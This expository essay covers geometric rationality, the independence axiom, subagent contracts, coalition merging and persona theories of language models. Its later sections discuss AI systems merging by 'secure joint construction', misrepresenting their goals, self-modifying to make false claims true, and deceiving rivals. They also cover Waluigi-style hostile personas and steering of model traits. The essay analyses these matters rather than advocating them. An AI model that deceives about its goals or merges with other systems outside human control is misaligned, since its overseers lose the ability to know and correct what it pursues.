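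A reader of that essay found a case where Thompson sampling chooses badly. You can guess the combination of a six-digit lock, for a payoff of 10 if you are right and 1 if you are wrong, or you can pass and get 9. Passing is obviously better. But under each hypothesis about the combination, the best action is to guess that combination, so Thompson sampling always guesses.

### Atlanta, Boston or California

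Garrabrant's example against independence is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta to Boston, and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like best of all. Garrabrant gives no numbers, but these fit his story:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlanta** | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| **Boston** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
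| **California** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, it is enough to compare products. If California isn't possible, the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob gets the job, in which case they will go to California. They have to decide what to do otherwise:

| If there is no offer | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
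| **Atlanta** | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.516 |
| **Boston** | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.470 |

Atlanta is now the better fallback. Bob already gains so much from the plan that it seems fair to follow Alice's preference if no offer comes. With these numbers, the couple switches to Atlanta when the chance of an offer exceeds one in seven. The switch violates independence, because both plans contain the same chance of California.

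The weights explain why the couple's preference changes. By the rescaling theorem, the Nash point also maximizes a weighted sum in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their utility. When only Atlanta and Boston are available, the couple's favorite option is a lottery with a 37.5% chance of Atlanta, which gives Alice 0.6875 and Bob 0.55. Bob's weight is then 1.25 times Alice's. When California is likely, the best plan gives Alice 0.60 and Bob 0.86, so Bob's weight falls to about 0.7 times Alice's. Atlanta has a higher weighted sum than Boston whenever this ratio is below 1.25, so the couple now prefers Atlanta. A couple that maximized expected utility would have to use one fixed ratio, and would rank the two cities the same way with or without California.

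One can keep the exponents fixed instead. Proofs from 2024 on "geometric utilitarianism" show that every Pareto optimal option maximizes some weighted geometric mean, as long as utilities aren't negative. Each person's exponent is their weight in the weighted sum times their utility, rescaled so that the exponents add up to one. If everyone's exponent is positive, there is only one best combination of utilities, and it shifts smoothly as the exponents change, whereas the option that maximizes a weighted sum can jump from one person's favorite to another's as the weights change.

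This is an advantage for describing compromises, but a weak argument that groups ought to choose this way. If Alice and Bob settled on Boston, exponents of 0.36 and 0.64 would make it the best option, and if they settled on Atlanta, 0.73 and 0.27 would. Exponents can be found to fit any deal that can't be improved for one person without making it worse for the other. The VNM theorem is much more demanding, since one utility function has to fit all of an agent's preferences at once.

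### Is the couple making a mistake?

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gives an argument that they are. Applied to the couple, it goes like this:

1. Before the news, they prefer the plan that ends in Atlanta if there is no offer.
2. If there is no offer, only Atlanta and Boston remain, and of those two they prefer Boston.
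3. A rational agent never follows a plan when it prefers the prospects of another plan it could follow.
4. If they intend to choose Boston, they break this rule before the news. If they intend to choose Atlanta, they break it afterward.

Gustafsson adds that rational preferences can't force anyone to break a requirement of rationality, so preferences like these must be irrational. He needs only these two principles to argue that a strict reversal like the couple's is irrational. He needs two more to argue the same about the people in Allais's example, and to defend the full independence axiom he also has to assume completeness and transitivity.

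The couple can also be money-pumped. Before the news, a trader offers them a contract that binds them to Atlanta if there is no offer, for a fee that lowers each one's utility by 0.03. Reasoning backward, they see that without the contract they would end up choosing Boston, so their plan scores only 0.470. With the contract it scores 0.57 × 0.83, or 0.473, so they sign. But Alice and Bob would each have been better off, by their own standards, if they had chosen Atlanta without paying the fee, so it doesn't matter here whether a couple has standards of its own.

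Garrabrant replies that the couple wouldn't need a contract. If there is no offer, they go to Atlanta as planned and don't want to switch, because they still care about the worlds where Bob got the job, and Bob did very well in those. The couple is updateless, meaning they act on the policy that looked best before the news. They pay no fee, and they also turn down a trader who waits for the bad news and then offers to sell them a move to Boston.

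This does stop both traders. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) explains why with a theorem that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond derived independence from the assumptions that agents carry out their plans and that their choices depend only on what can still happen. An agent that always carries out its plans is safe from money pumps even if its choices also depend on what might have been. The essay originally claimed that agents who merely foresee their own changes of mind are also safe. Thornley pointed out that they can pay for something they could have kept for free, as the couple does with the contract, and its author conceded the point.

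Thornley also raised a dilemma from Gustafsson's book. If the couple still prefer Boston when the time comes to move to Atlanta, they are acting against their own preferences. If they now prefer Atlanta, they have replaced the preferences they set out to defend. The essay's reply is that an agent can have preferences over whole courses of events, and that these never change. This seems to resolve the dilemma, but it requires admitting that the couple preferred Boston to Atlanta only on the condition that California had never been likely.

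Garrabrant goes further, writing that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake". In his view, every argument for it assumes that agents stop caring about possible worlds once they learn that they aren't in them. But as a reader of the 2026 essay observed, an updateless agent can still maximize expected utility. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility and sticks to it. Being updateless makes it safe for the couple to violate independence, but their reason for violating it has to come from fairness.

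### What it costs to keep the plan

The couple's consistency hurts Bob, who has just lost the job he wanted most. He now gets a utility of 0.3 in Atlanta instead of 0.7 in Boston because of good luck he could have had but didn't. Many people would think it fairer to let the unlucky partner choose the city. Garrabrant accepts that Bob is worse off in this world. He also agrees that if Bob could compensate Alice at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities and arrange the compensation afterward. He chose a major decision for the example so that compensation would be difficult.

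The couple must also decide which earlier moment counts. A week before the news, the chance of an offer was 80%, which favors Atlanta. Before Bob applied, it might have been 10%, which favors Boston. Garrabrant thinks that even a couple who never made a plan could reason that they would have chosen Atlanta, so they have to pick a moment at which to imagine themselves planning. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* complains that this sort of commitment requires a special time when one's strategy is fixed. Toy problems have a clear starting point, but it is hard to identify one for a married couple's policy on where to live.

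Another problem arises within a single choice, so sticking to a plan doesn't help. Suppose the couple can have Boston for certain, or a lottery with a 37.5% chance of Atlanta and a 62.5% chance of a smaller house in Boston. The smaller house is worth 0.48 to Alice and 0.68 to Bob, so it scores 0.326. Atlanta scores 0.30 and Boston 0.35, but the lottery scores 0.363. The couple would therefore give up Boston for the lottery, even though they rank both of its possible outcomes below Boston.

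One of Gustafsson's principles rules this out. He thinks even risk-averse people should accept the principle, and he notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends choices like those in Allais's example, accepts a stronger version. The couple can answer that they value giving Alice a chance, like the people who would rather toss a coin for Diamond's concert ticket. That may be a good answer for two people, but it means geometric rationality departs further from the standard theory than most critics of independence want.

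### Describing the outcomes more fully

Perhaps the couple can be fair and still have a utility function. One critic of Garrabrant suggested including the job offer in the description of each outcome. "Atlanta after missing out on California" is then a different outcome from "Atlanta when California was never possible", and the couple can rank the cities differently in each case without violating independence. Thornley similarly says of Allais's example that someone who ends up with nothing after turning down a sure prize may be more disappointed than someone who was always likely to get nothing.

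*On The Independence Axiom* objects that this makes independence impossible to violate. If outcomes can include any feature of the situation, a utility function can fit any behavior, so the axiom no longer guides choices.

The objection has some force here, because knowing that Bob missed out isn't enough to predict the couple's choice. They choose Atlanta if he had an 80% chance and Boston if he had a 10% chance, so the outcomes would have to include the probabilities of things that didn't happen. A utility function over such outcomes can reproduce the couple's choices, but only because someone has already used the product to work them out. Still, the critic is right that independence alone doesn't settle how much the couple may care about fairness. The disagreement is over whether it makes sense to care about the chance of something that didn't happen.

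### Where is zero?

The couple's ranking also depends on where we set the zero of each person's utility scale, which is arbitrary. Lowering Bob's zero so that every city scores 0.2 higher for him doesn't change his preferences. But Atlanta now scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 and Boston 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the couple prefers Atlanta even without California. In bargaining, the zero is the disagreement point. For Alice and Bob that might be divorce or living in separate cities, and these could produce different rankings.

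Maximizing a geometric mean doesn't work with negative utilities. An option worth −2 to Alice and −3 to Bob has a product of 6, which beats the product of 4 from an option worth 2 to each. Garrabrant's *The Geometric Expectation* (2022) speaks of maximizing "natural features", such as wealth, that usually have an obvious zero. A reader objected that most things people care about can be negative. Another replied that if utilities have a lower bound, one can shift them all above zero. A third asked how far to shift them, since that affects which option is chosen. When he finished the series, Garrabrant asked "Where do the zero points come from?" and said he didn't have a unified theory.

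Zero utilities are even more awkward for people who take the geometric mean over outcomes. *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* considers a gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. Someone who maximizes expected total welfare has to accept, while someone who maximizes the geometric mean can refuse, which is a point in favor of the geometric mean. But if destruction counts as zero, they would also have to refuse when the chance of destruction is one in a billion, whatever the prize. Garrabrant's definition is less extreme, because one terrible outcome doesn't bring the score to zero unless the whole lottery has an expected value of zero under some utility function.

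If the total includes welfare that the agent can't affect, the choice of mean may hardly matter. Saving ten lives among eight billion changes the total so little, proportionally, that the logarithm is almost a straight line over that range, and the geometric mean recommends nearly the same thing as the sum. The recommendations can differ much more if those ten people are the last ones alive. The agent might therefore need to know whether there are aliens in distant galaxies, whose welfare would add to the total, before deciding what risks to take on Earth.

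### From couples to individuals

Several critics would say that Alice and Bob, as a couple, don't have preferences but a procedure for making decisions, and that fair procedures needn't satisfy axioms about rational preference. Garrabrant asks why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't. He chose a couple to make the wish for fairness easy to see, but he thinks an individual can treat her different kinds of preference the same way.

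It isn't obvious that fairness between people carries over to the desires of one person. If the couple always did what Bob wanted, Alice would have a complaint. But a woman who always indulges her love of travel and never her love of gardening wrongs nobody, unless her love of gardening is itself someone who can be wronged. Lederman's point about marbles and matchsticks applies here too: a thing a person values has no interest in its own prospects.

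A person would also have to decide what counts as a part. Garrabrant adds utilities within each part and multiplies across parts, but has no general rule for where one part ends. If the parts are too large, a strong desire can override weaker ones in the same part. If they are too small, the person never maximizes anything. Someone with ten desires for ten different goods, who can pursue only one at a time, would pick one at random. Some readers proposed adding utilities that have a common currency and multiplying those that don't, which is sensible but doesn't settle the hard cases.

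She also can't ignore how the parts are grouped, though Garrabrant's three bettors could at fair odds. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol divide $90, and each gets nothing if they don't agree. The product of their shares is highest when each gets $30. But suppose Alice and Bob bargain as a pair and could make $20 each without Carol. If the pair's gain is the product of their two shares minus the 400 they could get without her, then maximizing that gain times Carol's share gives Alice and Bob about $34 each and Carol about $22.

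The way people divide their money may be the best everyday evidence for geometric rationality in individuals, but it looks more like ordinary diminishing returns, which a single utility function can represent. Many donors give a tenth of their income to charity and spend the rest on themselves. If the value of each use is proportional to the money spent on it, a weighted sum is maximized by giving everything or nothing, while a geometric mean with exponents of 0.1 and 0.9 is maximized by giving exactly a tenth. This faces the same objection as Jane's split donations, because the geometric mean is just as high for a 10% chance of giving everything away, and otherwise nothing, as for giving a tenth with certainty.

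## Will a coalition turn itself into a single expected-utility maximizer?

Garrabrant's couple can keep to a fair plan without a utility function, but they might still be better off with one. Wentworth came to believe something similar about committees. His *Why Subagents?* had claimed that a committee with gaps in its preferences wastes nothing, but the AI researcher Nate Soares convinced him that this ignored contracts between the members. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members would agree in advance to fill the gaps.

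### Giving up a veto

In their example, John and David share a pizza and get these utilities from it:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheese** | 0 | 0 |
| **Mushroom** | 2 | 1 |
| **Pepperoni** | 3 | 2 |
| **Anchovy** | 1 | 3 |
| **Sausage** | 4 | 4 |

Suppose John and David start with cheese and receive three offers, each to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one. Either can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They therefore end up with mushroom more often than they need to.

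Each could promise to give up that one veto. Some mushroom pizzas would then become anchovy, and some anchovy pizzas would become pepperoni. But they might eat less anchovy overall, which would leave David worse off. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw, made when the two sign the contract, that decides whether each promise takes effect. They set the probabilities so that anchovy stays exactly as frequent as before.

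If each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings, John's promise should always take effect and David's should do so with probability 2/3:

| Final pizza | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both keep their vetoes** | 6.3% | 14.1% | 21.9% | 57.8% |
| **Both give them up** | 1.6% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 57.8% |
| **Randomized contract** | 1.6% | 14.1% | 26.6% | 57.8% |

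The contract replaces some mushroom with pepperoni and changes nothing else. The gain is small, but both can expect it no matter how much David loves anchovy.

If both promises take effect, the committee has a complete ranking of the pizzas. If only John's does, the committee still won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or the reverse. A utility function can still represent the committee's preferences by giving those two pizzas the same number, because every other pizza is either better than both or worse than both.

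The general claim is that a contract of this kind helps whenever a system prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Making one promise more likely to take effect raises the third option's frequency, and making the other more likely lowers it, so some pair of probabilities leaves that frequency unchanged. If no such trio exists, one can group the options and number the groups from worst to best, and the numbers are a utility function.

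Wentworth and Lorell pose this as a challenge to economists. If a market has no representative agent, its traders could all gain from some contract they haven't signed, and somebody could earn a fee by arranging it. In practice, most of the work would probably be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people.

The argument has several conditions. John and David need the same beliefs about which offers are coming. If their beliefs differ, there may be no probabilities that suit them both, although they could also gain by betting with each other. They have to be able to agree on the contract's terms and enforce it. They also have to look ahead when they sign it but consider only the next pizza when they trade. That is odd behavior for two people, but it makes sense for a shortsighted agent if a designer or evolution sets its preferences beforehand.

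If they also look ahead while trading, a pizza's value includes what they could trade it for. Mushroom is worth having if many vegetarians will trade sausage for it, but it is worth less as the time left to trade runs out. The contract would then have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking. Even a complete ranking of pizzas isn't enough for expected-utility maximization, which also requires the other VNM axioms.

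### Is foresight enough?

Thornley replied that the loss comes from the shortsighted veto, not from the gap. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The rule he proposed for the egg and the wedding album forbids them to keep the mushroom, because both would rather end up with pepperoni. They avoid the loss without a contract, and they still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

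If they don't foresee the second swap, they may keep the mushroom. But they won't know what they missed, so the loss gives them no reason to change their preferences. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

Wentworth answered that agents can look ahead and still not know which trades they will be offered. Thornley's rule can handle this by treating the first swap as a lottery. Suppose John and David have a 50% chance of later being offered pepperoni, which they would accept. Swapping mushroom for anchovy then gives John an expected utility of 2, the same as keeping the mushroom, and raises David's from 1 to 2.5, so they should swap. If the chance is lower, the swap reduces John's expected utility, and the rule lets them either swap or keep the mushroom.

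Filling a gap doesn't always help a shortsighted agent, either. Suppose that half the time, a woman who picks the album can then swap it for the egg plus a dollar. The other half of the time, if she picks the egg, she can swap it for the album plus a dollar. If she can't foresee these offers, she misses a dollar half the time, whether she always picks the egg, always picks the album or chooses at random.

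Wentworth pointed out that the agents in Thornley's counterexamples are only indifferent to filling their gaps, and none actively prefers to keep them. Thornley acknowledged that this is a problem for anyone who wants the gaps to last, and that he hadn't solved it.

### How much of the ranking gets filled in?

An agent might also fill the gaps in its preferences by accident, because each option it turns down restricts what it may choose later. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that this process has limits for agents that follow Petersen's rule.

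Petersen and Eric Chen argue that the gaps in an agent's preferences don't close at all when the agent knows what choices it may face. A hungry and thirsty mule, for example, might be unable to rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five meters away. Once it starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water.

Gaps can close when the agent discovers outcomes it had never considered. Suppose the woman takes the album instead of the egg with a dollar, and only then learns that she could swap the album for the plain egg. Under the rule, she must then keep the album, although she never preferred it to the egg.

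Petersen's bound applies if the outcomes fall into classes and the agent can rank any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent can then always choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. If the classes are eggs and albums, for example, the woman can always choose freely between the best egg and the best album. The proof doesn't cover chance events.

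This is reassuring for the woman, but few committees have preferences of this form. John and David can rank anchovy against sausage and sausage against mushroom, but not anchovy against mushroom, so their pizzas don't fall into such classes. The same is true of any committee that can't rank some pair of options but whose members agree on a best one.

Wentworth and Petersen also disagree about what counts as filling a gap. Wentworth thinks the rule just fills the gaps at the start, because after choosing a plan the agent acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen looks at which plans the agent could have chosen, and adding a dollar to the egg still wouldn't settle the choice of plan.

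Their models also differ. As Petersen describes it, Wentworth and Lorell's committee looks one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers something else. Petersen's agent compares whole plans and gives no special treatment to what it already has. Wentworth's objection seems right for a coalition that makes one plan and keeps it. If John and David compare all their plans, including randomized ones, they have to reject keeping both vetoes, because the contract is better for both of them.

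### Why merging looks efficient

A more general argument for merging starts from the graph used for Harsanyi's theorem. If members share the same beliefs and can randomize, every Pareto optimal plan maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. They could bargain however they like, work out which weights make the agreed plan optimal, and hand over their resources to a single agent that maximizes that weighted sum. If several plans tie, as when Alice and Bob divide cakes, the members can first toss a coin to decide what kind of agent to create.

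The couple choosing between Atlanta and Boston could do this too. They would choose the weights based on fairness, but an expected-utility maximizer could carry out the plan. If members have different beliefs, Critch's shifting weights replace the fixed ones.

*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) studies how far merging goes when groups join step by step through binding agreements. This depends on whether members calculate the gain they share from everything they expect to follow from an agreement or only from the immediate payoff. If they count everything, each merger can make them all better off. When merging is beneficial in the long run, n agents form a single coalition within n − 1 moves. The paper warns that such a coalition may be efficient for its members but a cartel to everyone else.

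### Ngo's objections

In a 2025 proposal for coalitional agency, Ngo accepts that merging would be efficient under ideal conditions, but argues that real coalitions can't assume those conditions hold. As in the cake example, members can lie about what they want, and the loser of a coin toss may back out. No one can list every decision the coalition will face, so members can't check in advance how a given set of weights will affect them.

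Suppose Alice and Bob create an agent that cares equally about each of them getting dessert. One of Alice's friends then offers the agent a small discount on pies if Alice eats them. The agent may spend Bob's resources on pies for Alice. Bob could have insisted on a rule against this, but only if he had foreseen it.

Ngo compares a full merger to a marriage in which one spouse makes every decision and promises to consider the other's interests. This arrangement would avoid contradictory decisions, but few people would trust a spouse with that much power. Most couples divide the decisions and accept some inefficiency, as countries do when they choose democracy.

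He therefore expects members to bargain over procedures instead of outcomes, and to look for incentive-compatible ones, in which each member does best by acting honestly. Members could each control one type of decision, vote between two options or let one member choose who decides. His best-known example is "I cut, you choose". This guarantees each person at least half the cake by their own standards, but it doesn't always reward honesty. If Alice is cutting and knows that Bob loves the cherry, she can put it on a small piece, expecting him to choose that one, and keep the rest.

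Adding up utilities can also be compatible with honesty if members can pay. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) procedure, a group chooses the option with the highest total reported value, and each member pays for the loss that his or her report causes the others. Suppose living in Atlanta rather than Boston is worth $10,000 to Alice, and living in Boston rather than Atlanta is worth $6,000 to Bob. They go to Atlanta and Alice pays $6,000. She can't lower the price by lying. If Bob claimed $11,000, he would get Boston but pay $10,000, which is more than it is worth to him.

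The payments have to go to someone outside the couple, though, because if Bob received Alice's payment, he could raise it by exaggerating his preferences. The procedure also assumes that both value money in proportion to its amount. The procedure shows that Ngo's objection about lying isn't decisive, but using it can cost the couple a lot of money.

### When does a group behave like one agent?

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group as a collective agent if modeling it as rationally pursuing a goal predicts its behavior, including how it responds to changes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed how much individual citizens valued pollution, as a tax might, and tried to predict the results by giving each country a single utility function.

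Compared with a forecast that ignored these changes, the single-agent model reduced the average error by 95% when countries used VCG and by 89% when the median vote won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the model did 9% worse than that forecast.

VCG and median voting both reward honesty in settings like this one, so a procedure can discourage lying and still produce something close to a single agent. The simulation was meant as a proof of concept, and it used simple preferences that fit a country's utility function well. Still, it suggests that Ngo's procedures differ less from a single utility function than they seem to.

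### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo sketches a procedure for a whole mind. He draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a prediction that the brain makes true by acting. Lee and colleagues, who include Ngo, similarly treat a probability distribution as an agent: one that likes cats gives a high probability to petting a cat. The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to give more weight to the more confident ones, but a subagent could then gain influence by exaggerating its confidence. Ngo's alternative has three parts:

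- **Prediction markets for beliefs.** Subagents bet on what will happen. They can specialize in what they know and profit from correcting inconsistent prices.
- **Auctions for actions.** Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward. Someone who expects a complicated plan can profit by predicting any part of it, but someone who wants it to succeed needs control over all of it.
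- **Votes for values.** Nothing that happens later can show which value was right, so there is no way to settle a bet. Ngo suggests a lottery weighted by votes, like the one in Newberry and Ord's parliament.

The coalition would take its beliefs from the market's prices and its goals from the result of the vote. Ngo hypothesizes that expected-utility maximizers bargaining over procedures would often settle on something like this. He cites Critch's theorem as support, since the parties in it bet their influence on their forecasts. But those parties know each other's beliefs, so although the theorem gives a reason to bet, it doesn't show that a market would emerge among members who can lie.

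Each part still has incentive problems. Ngo says a rational subagent will never bid more than the reward it expects, but one reader noted that it might overbid now to mislead its rivals and gain later. Ngo acknowledges that the voting lottery rewards extreme opening demands. The lottery is also similar to the random-citizen rule that didn't fit a single-agent model in Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation, although their citizens didn't negotiate first.

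In 2025, Ngo called the theory vague and tentative and said it needed a more rigorous formulation. One recent project from the researchers Ngo mentors treats a person's past, present and future selves as players whose interests partly conflict, much as Ainslie does.

He also wants the theory to apply at every scale, from subagents to civilizations. A critic replied that evolution strongly favors full cooperation among the parts of one body, because they survive or die together, but less so among members of a community, who can prosper at each other's expense. If so, the case for merging is stronger inside a person than between people.

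### Merging under supervision

Some of Ngo's objections would disappear if members could verify what they were creating. Tim Freeman proposed a way for AI systems to do this, which Wei Dai developed under the name "secure joint construction". Two systems agree on a program and watch each other build a new machine that runs it. Both then transfer their resources to the machine and shut down, so neither is left to break the agreement.

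Ngo replied that this works only if the systems have explicit utility functions to combine. If their goals are inside a neural network that neither system can interpret, they don't know what to put in the new program. A system with explicit goals could also misrepresent them. It might claim that it gets very angry without cake, then rebuild itself to make the claim true. The construction would prove the system's current goals, but not the goals it had before the bargaining began.

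Dai suggested basing the merger on each system's original goals, which a very intelligent AI could infer from records of how that system was trained. Ngo doubts this, because a system's ability to deceive grows along with its rival's ability to detect deception. Another participant thought systems might learn to reveal their inner workings on condition that the other did the same. They disagree largely about whether advanced agents will be able to find out each other's goals. Supervised construction solves the problem of broken promises, but the members still need honest information to bargain well.

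Dai also worries that easy merging would pressure agents with complicated goals, including people, to simplify those goals to join a powerful coalition before they understood what they wanted. Ngo sees precedents in companies, which can merge partly because they have a simple goal, shareholder value, and in royal marriages, which united countries by treating a ruler's interests as the country's own.

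*Coalitional agency*, an earlier essay by Ngo, however, draws on Bostrom's argument that agents with many different goals will want to preserve those goals. Ngo thinks this gives existing agents a reason to cooperate against competition that rewards simpler goals. It is much less clear whether they could do so before the first large mergers.

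## Are trained neural networks composed of subagents?

Two AI systems would struggle to merge on fair terms if neither could read the goals in its own neural network, and even more if each network contained several subagents with different goals. Lee and colleagues have a mathematical theory of how such subagents could combine. Other researchers have looked inside language models for characters and competing tendencies that might be subagents.

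In this theory, a subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes. For a language model, the outcomes can be the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next. When an outcome occurs, the subagent's welfare is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because developers train language models to maximize the log-probability of real text. The network is the logarithmic pool of its subagents.

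The last step of a typical network makes this kind of pooling natural. The network gives each token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Exponentials turn sums into products, so if the scores are the sum of contributions from several parts of the network, the probabilities are a rescaled product of the exponentials of those contributions, which is a logarithmic pool.

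The theory does not distinguish between expecting something and wanting it. This is reasonable for a system that writes text, since it tends to produce the tokens to which it assigns high probability. But a model trained on thousands of crime novels may expect a murder on the next page, which is a weak reason to say it wants one.

### How both parts can gain

Suppose two equally weighted subagents favor the same outcome but disagree about the other two. The last column shows the welfare each subagent expects if the outcome is drawn from that row's distribution.

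| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First subagent alone** | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.358 |
| **Second subagent alone** | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.358 |
| **Logarithmic pool** | 0.9375 | 0.031 | 0.031 | −0.318 |
| **Linear pool** | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.445 |

The logarithmic pool gives little probability to any outcome that either subagent considers very unlikely, which leaves more for their shared favorite, so both gain. The linear pool leaves the favorite at 0.90 and makes each subagent's least favorite outcome more likely, so both lose.

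In general, a subagent's gain from joining is

H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − D(P‖Pᵢ),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here the gain is 0.0805 − 0.0408 = 0.0397. Joining pays only if the pool is more decisive than the subagent was alone. This makes it an odd measure of welfare, because each subagent would do better still, at −0.105, if outcome 1 were certain.

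Lee and colleagues prove several results about such gains:

- **Two outcomes.** Pooling can't help one of two subagents without hurting the other. If they give an outcome 90% and 60%, the logarithmic pool gives it 79%, which is better for the less confident subagent and worse for the other. If they favor opposite outcomes, both lose.
- **Linear pooling.** However many outcomes there are, a linear pool can't help one subagent without hurting another, because it is more uncertain than its members are on average.
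- **Three or more outcomes.** A logarithmic pool can help every member, however many there are. But some sets of subagents are incompatible, and no choice of weights helps them all.
- **Parts of parts.** A subagent can gain while one of its own parts loses. The first subagent in the table could itself be an equal pool of a part that is almost certain of outcome 1 and a part that gives outcome 2 a probability of 83%. Joining the larger pool lowers the latter's expected welfare from −0.58 to −2.42.

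### Does a good persona strengthen a bad one?

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of the Nintendo character Luigi. The effect is that training a model to have a good trait, such as helpfulness, can make it easier to bring out the opposite trait. They prove a version of this in which Luigi is the part of the pool with the good trait. If Luigi's weight rises while the pool's behavior stays almost the same, and no part aligned with Luigi loses weight, then some part opposed to Luigi must gain weight.

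Suppose three parts influence whether a reply is helpful or hostile. Luigi's odds of a helpful reply are 1,024 to 1, Waluigi's are 1 to 1,024, and a neutral part's are even.

| | Luigi's weight | Waluigi's weight | Neutral weight | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 80% |
| **Behavior stays the same** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 80% |
| **Luigi takes weight from the neutral part** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 89% |
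| **Luigi takes weight from Waluigi** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 94% |

Waluigi gains only if the network has to end up no more helpful than before. The theorem depends on this assumption, which is a strange one to make about training, because people train networks to change how they behave.

Lee and colleagues defend the assumption in two ways. First, if every part benefits from the pool, then after a small enough change in the network's behavior, some pool can still benefit them all. This might give a coalition a reason to stay close to its old behavior, but it doesn't show that training keeps it there. Second, developers often penalize a model for moving far from its original behavior. This is a better reason, although developers weigh the penalty against the improvement they want and rarely rule out change altogether.

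Another problem with the simplest version of the theorem is that it assumes there is only one Waluigi and no other part loses weight. Luigi and Waluigi then can't both gain weight, because the weights must add up to one. For the result to hold, a neutral part must lose some weight, as in the example.

### Many ways to divide the same network

The main difficulty is that one can't identify a network's parts from its behavior. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of distinct parts, two or more. One can choose all but one of the parts almost arbitrarily and then calculate the last so that the pool equals the original distribution.

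A network that gives helpful replies 80% of the time, for instance, is an equal pool of a part that is helpful 94% of the time and a part that flips a coin. It is also an equal pool of a part that is helpful 99.3% of the time and a part that is hostile 90% of the time. Both descriptions are exact, so being able to describe the network as containing a hostile part, or Waluigi, is no evidence that one exists.

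Requiring every subagent to benefit rules out some of these divisions but leaves many. For example, pooling (0.91, 0.078, 0.012) with (0.91, 0.012, 0.078) also gives the logarithmic pool in the first table, to within rounding, and both of these subagents benefit too.

Even the pooling rule is open to choice. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a language model, before assistant training, as a mixture of possible authors. One could generate its next reply by drawing an author who fits the conversation, then drawing a reply from that author. This is a linear pool, so by Lee and colleagues' theorem its members can't all gain from belonging to it.

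Lee and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't identify parts in any particular model. They call the Waluigi analysis a theoretical baseline and say that its components need not be interpretable or match any circuit in the network. "Persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are only convenient names for components of the probability model.

Evidence for real subagents therefore has to come from elsewhere. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit suggests testing whether treating something as an agent helps to predict it, which is much the same test that Jørgensen and colleagues applied to groups. Both a network and its parts would have to pass this test for the network to be made of subagents.

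### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an earlier, less mathematical theory of parts, in which human values consist of "shards", influences on decisions that are created by past rewards and activated by particular situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, and over time a friendship shard forms.

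*shard theory is it true for humans* describes another of their examples, in which a baby who likes juice learns to grab the pouch, then to look for it, and eventually to work out where it might be. Developers often train AI systems with rewards too, so the same process might produce shards in a neural network.

The theory is a plausible account of how habits become more like goals. But it had no mathematical definition of a shard, so researchers couldn't say which parts of a network belonged to one. Behavior can also depend on the situation without coming from separate parts. For example, a thermostat that keeps a house at 20 degrees by day and 16 at night has one rule with two settings.

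### Personas inside language models

More recent work measures and changes what happens inside the network. Much of it concerns personas, which *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines as consistent sets of tendencies across a model's responses. The most familiar persona is the Assistant, the helpful character that developers train chatbots to play.

Researchers often represent a trait as a direction in the network's internal activity. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) computed a direction for altruism by recording this activity while a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, gave altruistic and non-altruistic answers, then subtracting one average from the other. Adding such a direction to the activity while the model writes is called steering. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) reports that steering with similar internal features raised a model's neuroticism score from 0.21 to 0.44, and steering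 the opposite way lowered it to 0.10. The model still gave valid answers about as often as before.

A trait that researchers can turn up and down isn't necessarily a subagent, because a single character with adjustable traits would respond in the same way. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds that researchers construct the directions used to adjust these traits from a contrast they have chosen. A direction may let them control flattery, for example, without corresponding to a separate mind.

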